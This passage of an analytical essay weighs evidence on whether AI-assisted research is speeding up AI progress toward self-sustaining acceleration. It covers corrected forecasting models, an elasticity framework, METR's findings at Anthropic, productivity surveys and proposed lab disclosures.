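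The forecasters accepted another of titotal's objections, that the model, run backwards, implied AI had already sped up research since 2022 by much more than they themselves believed. The code had incorrectly filled in the speed-up between the present (1.1-fold) and the arrival of a superhuman coder (8.5-fold). Halfway between the two, it used a speed-up of about 3.1-fold, when Lifland had intended about 1.9-fold. Correcting this alone made the median date for a superhuman coder nine months later. This correction, together with others from another critic and a few of the forecasters' own, moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%.

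While building the newer model, the AI Futures Project also found that the old one had left out diminishing returns to software research. In the old model, if AI doubled the speed of research, software improved twice as fast indefinitely. With Lifland's median estimates and the accelerating curve, the old model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new one predicts December 2031. About two years of this nearly five-year difference come from diminishing returns and smaller speed-ups from AI before it can do all the coding.

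## Checking the model against evidence from AI laboratories

The forecasts so far estimate the strength of the loop mostly from research done by humans. AI laboratories now use their own models for much of their research, so we can also look for the loop directly. If it is above its threshold, each improvement in AI should already speed up research enough to bring the next one sooner, even without more staff or chips. Cunningham and colleagues proposed a way to check this in September 2026, and tentatively concluded that the loop is below the threshold but getting stronger.

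### Three elasticities

Cunningham and colleagues follow an improvement in software once round the loop and multiply three elasticities:

strength of the loop = return to research × response of research to capability × response of capability to software

Progress accelerates by itself if the product exceeds one.

The return to research is the ratio of growth rates used earlier to estimate r. Software efficiency has improved about threefold a year, and laboratories' staff and chips have also grown about threefold a year, so the model uses a return of one.

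To estimate how software affects capability, they use the finding that the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about 6.5 points whenever training compute grows by a factor of e. They assume that better software has the same effect as more compute, so a 1% gain in software efficiency adds about 0.065 points. This assumption would be wrong if new methods help mostly at larger scales. But they suggest that laboratories may have found so many such methods because they were scaling up, and that a laboratory short of chips would look for different ones.

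The response of research to capability is the hardest to measure, and they have almost no direct evidence for it. They therefore work out how large it would have to be:

1 / (1 × 6.5) = 0.154

For one improvement in software to lead to another of the same size, each extra point on the index has to raise research effort by about 15%. A 1% improvement in software adds 0.065 points, which would then raise research effort by 1%, and the extra research would improve software by another 1%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research about 15% more productive.

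### Where the 9% comes from

To compare this threshold with experience, Cunningham and colleagues start in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet together with its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineering at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a survey that Anthropic published with another model, Claude Mythos Preview, its engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point. The strength of the loop is then:

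1 × (ln 4 / 16) × 6.5 = 0.56

The fourfold gain is the weakest number here. Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high, and they divide it by the score of a different model from the one the engineers described. The figure also measures people's productivity, and people are only one input to research. If labour makes up a third of research input and the supply of experiments doesn't change, a fourfold gain in labour productivity raises research effort by only about 60%.

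The next table varies the gain. The lower two values are the ends of the range that technical workers reported in a METR survey, and the highest is what Anthropic's staff reported in October 2026. The table also replaces the threefold yearly improvement in software with Ho's best guess of tenfold, which raises the return to research to about 2.1.

| Gain over 16 points | Gain per point | Strength, software 3-fold a year | Strength, software 10-fold a year | Labour only, 3-fold a year | Labour only, 10-fold a year |
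|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 2% | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 2-fold | 4% | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| 4-fold | 9% | 0.56 | 1.18 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| 12-fold | 17% | 1.01 | 2.12 | 0.34 | 0.71 |

Software progress matters as much as the productivity figure. With a fourfold productivity gain, raising software progress from threefold to tenfold a year takes the loop from well below the threshold to above it. The bottom row is too favourable to an explosion, because the staff who reported a twelvefold gain were using a newer model, which presumably scores more than 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

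The return to research may also have fallen recently. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave this input out because nobody outside the laboratories knows how much weight it deserves. Even with a weight of 5%, an input that grew 100-fold in a year would lower the return from 1 to about 0.86 and raise the threshold from 15% per point to about 18%. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who likewise find that each unit of AI progress has taken more resources than the last, and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That weakens the loop, but the research equation already includes this effect, and the loop can still accelerate if AI adds research effort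 fast enough.

A different problem with the 9% is that it may understate the strength of the loop. It is an average over all 16 points, but the condition depends on what the next point would add. If the gain per point started at zero and rose steadily, an average of 9% means the last point added about 17%, which is above the threshold. Under the same assumption, a twofold gain overall would mean the last point added about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the gain per point to be rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

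They suggest a second way to estimate how strongly research responds to capability, which treats budget shares as elasticities, as Ho and Whitfill did. It multiplies the share of the budget spent on running AI researchers by the value of a one-point improvement, measured in extra AI labour. The 2023 study mentioned earlier implies that a one-point improvement is worth between 0.15 and 0.3. For the estimated response to reach 0.154, a laboratory would therefore have to spend at least half its research budget on running AI researchers.

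No laboratory publishes that share. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day by mid-August, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. That is about $150,000 over a working year of 250 days. The heaviest tenth of users each used more than $7,000 a day. We can't convert these figures into a share without knowing the average use per researcher and the rest of the budget.

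### A doubled pace at Anthropic

The most important new evidence comes from METR's 11-week investigation inside Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main result, that since October 2025 Anthropic's models have been improving 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

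METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's guess that AI use accounts for about 80% of it, a number METR calls very uncertain. Few people had expected such a large acceleration so soon. In August 2025, a panel of experts gave a median chance of 20% that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) gave 8%.

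A doubled pace is not the same as self-sustaining acceleration, because Anthropic's staff and chips kept growing during the year. Suppose this outside growth would by itself raise the index at a pace P, and the loop has strength f. The loop adds f times whatever the total pace turns out to be, so once the pace has settled:

total pace = P + f × total pace = P / (1 − f)

With f = 0.5, the pace doubles and then stays there. METR's estimate of 1.9 corresponds to an f of about 0.47, and its wider range of 1.3 to 3 corresponds to 0.23 to 0.67. If AI caused only 80% of the acceleration, f is about 0.38. The fourfold productivity gain implied an f of 0.56, which would make the pace 2.3 times the old one. The two estimates agree fairly well, and both are below the threshold.

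But the formula only works once the pace has settled, and Anthropic's may still be rising. A loop with a strength above one would also reach 1.9 times the old pace as it sped up. METR saw no sign that a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data would stop progress over the next 12 months. However, its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and it is not confident in the conclusion.

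The cause of the acceleration is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, but traced it to reasoning models. A new method can therefore speed up progress without any feedback from AI to research. METR thinks causes other than such feedback probably played a large part in late 2025. It adds that its index could exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

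Outsiders can't check most of this. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR as saying that Anthropic cut most of the evidence METR had found most informative from a report of about 100 pages. The public case depends heavily on the index, including scores for models that Anthropic has not released. Anthropic's estimate was 1.7 when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, and adding those scores raised the estimate to 1.9. METR's investigators did see pretraining records, compute figures and inference spending, and they interviewed about 15 staff.

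Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that many of METR's conclusions match his own but that it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up research. He defended the removals by arguing that details of what drives the speed-up would help others go faster, and he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints his statement.

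Several forecasters have changed their minds. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi reports that Christiano, who argued for a gradual takeoff in 2018, now expects very rapid progress very soon. The AI Futures Project has also shortened its timelines. These forecasters are well informed, but their judgements rest partly on the same report, so we shouldn't count them as separate evidence.

### What the activity figures measure

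Most of the other numbers that laboratories publish about AI doing research measure how much AI is used. To estimate the strength of the loop, we need to know how much additional progress that use brings.

Anthropic's index of its own research puts the share of work that Claude "leads", under human supervision, at less than 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August, as rated by Anthropic's own models. The index measures who directs the work, not how much faster research becomes. If every kind of task used to take equal effort, all the tasks were necessary, and Claude did its 26% instantly, research would be only 1.35 times as fast, because the other 74% would take as long as before. Claude may also help people with that work, but the share it leads doesn't measure this help.

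The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam points out in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that Claude collaborates on or leads more than 90% of the tasks in Anthropic's graph but completes none of them autonomously. Staff interviewed by METR also said that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more.

OpenAI reports that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August. Counting agents, the workforce would be 4.1 times as large if an agent's workday were worth as much as a researcher's, but only 1.3 times as large if it were worth a tenth as much. Experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its available compute had grown significantly too. Agents needed at least one human intervention in over half of the successful tasks that would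 take a person four to eight hours, and high-level planning remained a tiny part of their work.

Naam uses the same report to argue that AI research is much harder than benchmarks suggest. On tasks that would take a human less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's agents succeeded without intervention 86% of the time. He estimates that their time horizon at 80% success was roughly 15 minutes, and that they did little better in July than on average over the seven months. Extrapolating from benchmarks would give a time horizon of about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model of that period, or 16 times as long.

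The gap is real, but part of it may come from how researchers use the agents. A researcher can interrupt an agent because the plan has changed, and the task no longer counts as autonomous. Researchers also tend to give better agents vaguer and more difficult work, which could keep the measured success rate flat while the agents improve. OpenAI says success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty.

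Naam's figure mostly concerns when AI could do research alone. The loop can strengthen earlier if AI assistance makes human researchers much more productive. METR (2026) similarly thought Anthropic's February risk report had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. Naam separately estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. That implies a strength of 0.1 to 0.2, close to the table's result when a fourfold gain affects labour alone and software improves threefold a year.

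### Why the share of code is not an elasticity

Claude now writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its products and systems. This share at one moment doesn't measure the strength of the feedback loop, which depends on an elasticity, or how much research speeds up in response to better AI. For example, compilers, which turn human-readable code into machine instructions, have written almost all machine code for decades. Their share can't rise much further, and it doesn't show how much a better compiler would speed up research.

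If writing code takes 30% of a research team's time and AI makes coding five times as fast, the team's work takes 76% of the time it used to, so research is about 1.3 times as fast. If AI wrote all the code instantly, research would still be only 1.4 times as fast, because the other 70% of the work would take as long as before. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports an example of this limit at Anthropic, where reviewing code became the bottleneck once Claude was writing so much of it.

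The figures for Anthropic show a smaller speed-up in capabilities than in coding output or reported staff productivity. Cunningham and colleagues cite company data showing that engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Staff using the latest internal model said in October that they were about twelve times as productive. Yet the capability index was rising only about twice as fast as before. The figures cover different periods and groups of staff, and extra code may take time to produce better models. Still, putting the eightfold or twelvefold figure directly into the research equation would have greatly overestimated the acceleration.

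METR gives several reasons why people overestimate their own gains. In a May survey of technical workers, METR (2026) distinguishes the speed of work from its value. Someone using an AI agent may produce ten extra charts that nobody would previously have thought worth making. Making them by hand would have taken days, so the worker reports a large gain in speed, but the charts add little value. METR therefore also asks about value, though people find that harder to judge. METR also regards the twelvefold figure as very weak evidence, because it comes from quick polls on Slack and because faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

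METR's randomised trials avoid the problem of self-reporting, but they have become less reliable for other reasons. In early 2025, METR found that AI tools slowed down experienced open-source developers. It began a larger trial that August, but many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do any of the work without AI. METR (2026) thinks this probably biases the measured speed-up downwards, since those who gain most from AI are the most likely to stay away. Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour also changed who took part. Many developers now run several agents at once, which makes the time spent on each task hard to define. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), newer models make developers materially faster, but the trial can no longer measure by how much.

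### Narrow gains and temporary spurts

Public benchmarks can't settle the question either. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that they show a good deal about what AI systems can do but not how much those systems speed up AI development. Cunningham and colleagues also separate narrow capability, the ability to improve AI software, from broad capability, the ability to do economically valuable work in general. Only narrow capability feeds back into the loop, but benchmarks mix the two.

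If AI became very good at making training programs run faster but no better at running a business or judging a medical case, software efficiency could keep accelerating while the economy hardly changed. Broad capability would accelerate too if each gain in software efficiency kept improving it by as much as before. It might not if, for example, laboratories had plenty of programming problems with answers that can be checked automatically but little good training data for other work. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term.

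AI performance already differs greatly between kinds of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that time horizons are about 20 times as long on a class of easily checked software tasks as on METR's tasks. Its author had expected a factor of about four. This gap makes it more plausible that AI can improve the easily tested parts of AI software, but it also makes success on those parts weaker evidence of broad ability.

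Even within AI research, some results are easier to check than others. An agent can immediately measure whether a change makes a model run faster, but it may have to train a large model to find out whether a new architecture is better. Cunningham and colleagues show that a self-improvement loop with this kind of unevenness can speed up growth temporarily.

For example, suppose training involves two kinds of computation that each take half the total, and AI can improve only the second. Making the second kind ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 55, and making it a thousand times as efficient cuts the total to just over 50. Suppose also that the loop would have a strength of 3 if AI could improve everything. The second kind starts with half the total, so the strength is 1.5 and its improvement accelerates. Once it has become twice as efficient, it takes 25 of the remaining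 75 units. Its share has fallen to a third, so the strength is down to 1 and the acceleration ends, with training as a whole only a third more efficient than at the start.

In one METR experiment, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain and ran into diminishing returns much later. Cunningham and colleagues compare the agents to apple pickers who quickly take the low fruit but can't reach the rest.

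The writer and podcaster Dwarkesh Patel draws the opposite conclusion from mathematics, according to Noahpinion. AI systems went from adding unreliably in 2023 to solving famous problems in 2026, and he argues that AI research similarly contains many easy gains for a system with enough persistence. Both views could be right if each new model can find somewhat harder improvements than the last. The self-improvement loop depends on how quickly the plateau rises from one model to the next, which the NanoGPT curve can't show because it comes from a single run.

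### Measurements that would tell the models apart

Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories for three kinds of data that they could publish without giving away their methods:

- How fast software efficiency is improving, preferably measured at several scales of training. In the table above, this decides whether a fourfold productivity gain puts the loop above or below its threshold.
- How much of the research budget goes to staff, data, experiments and running AI researchers, and how each share changes over time. A laboratory could also publish its total spending with an index of its own input prices, which would show how fast research effort is growing.
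- How much AI contributes directly, such as the share of technical advances it produces, and how well it does on real training problems when it works alone.

They also propose a cheap survey to find out whether experiments limit research. Managers would estimate how much faster research would go with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If the gain from doubling both is much larger than the two separate gains combined, the inputs are hard to substitute for each other.

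However, doubling the number of researchers may be too small a change to reveal the elasticity of substitution. With equal weights and λ = 0.6, it would speed up progress by 19% if the elasticity is 0.5 and by 23% if it is one, a difference no manager could detect. With ten times the researchers, the gains are 43% and 100%. A laboratory can't hire ten times the staff for a trial, but it could give randomly chosen teams ten times as many AI agents while keeping their budget for experiments the same. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour in this way as a cheaper version of the full experiment.

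The trial described earlier, in which some teams get a new model and others keep the old one, would directly measure how model capability affects research.

Safety restrictions sometimes create similar comparisons by accident. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI limited its Astra models to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class work fell by 59% in the training that OpenAI analysed. Researchers moved most of the freed computing power to other models, so the total hardly changed. OpenAI published these allocations but not how much research slowed. That figure would have helped show how much the strongest models matter to research when total computing power stays the same, though the security work also took up researchers' time, which could also have slowed research.

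To distinguish narrow acceleration from broad acceleration, laboratories would have to report both their scores on programming and mathematics and their progress on work that is hard to check, such as choosing research directions. If only programming and mathematics speed up, the self-improvement loop may be running out of the kinds of improvement it can make.

The pace of progress over the next few years will also help test the model, provided laboratories report how fast their staff and compute are growing. If both grow at a steady rate, a loop of strength 0.56 should raise the pace of progress to about 2.3 times its old level and keep it there. A loop of strength above one would keep raising the pace, at least until progress met a bottleneck.
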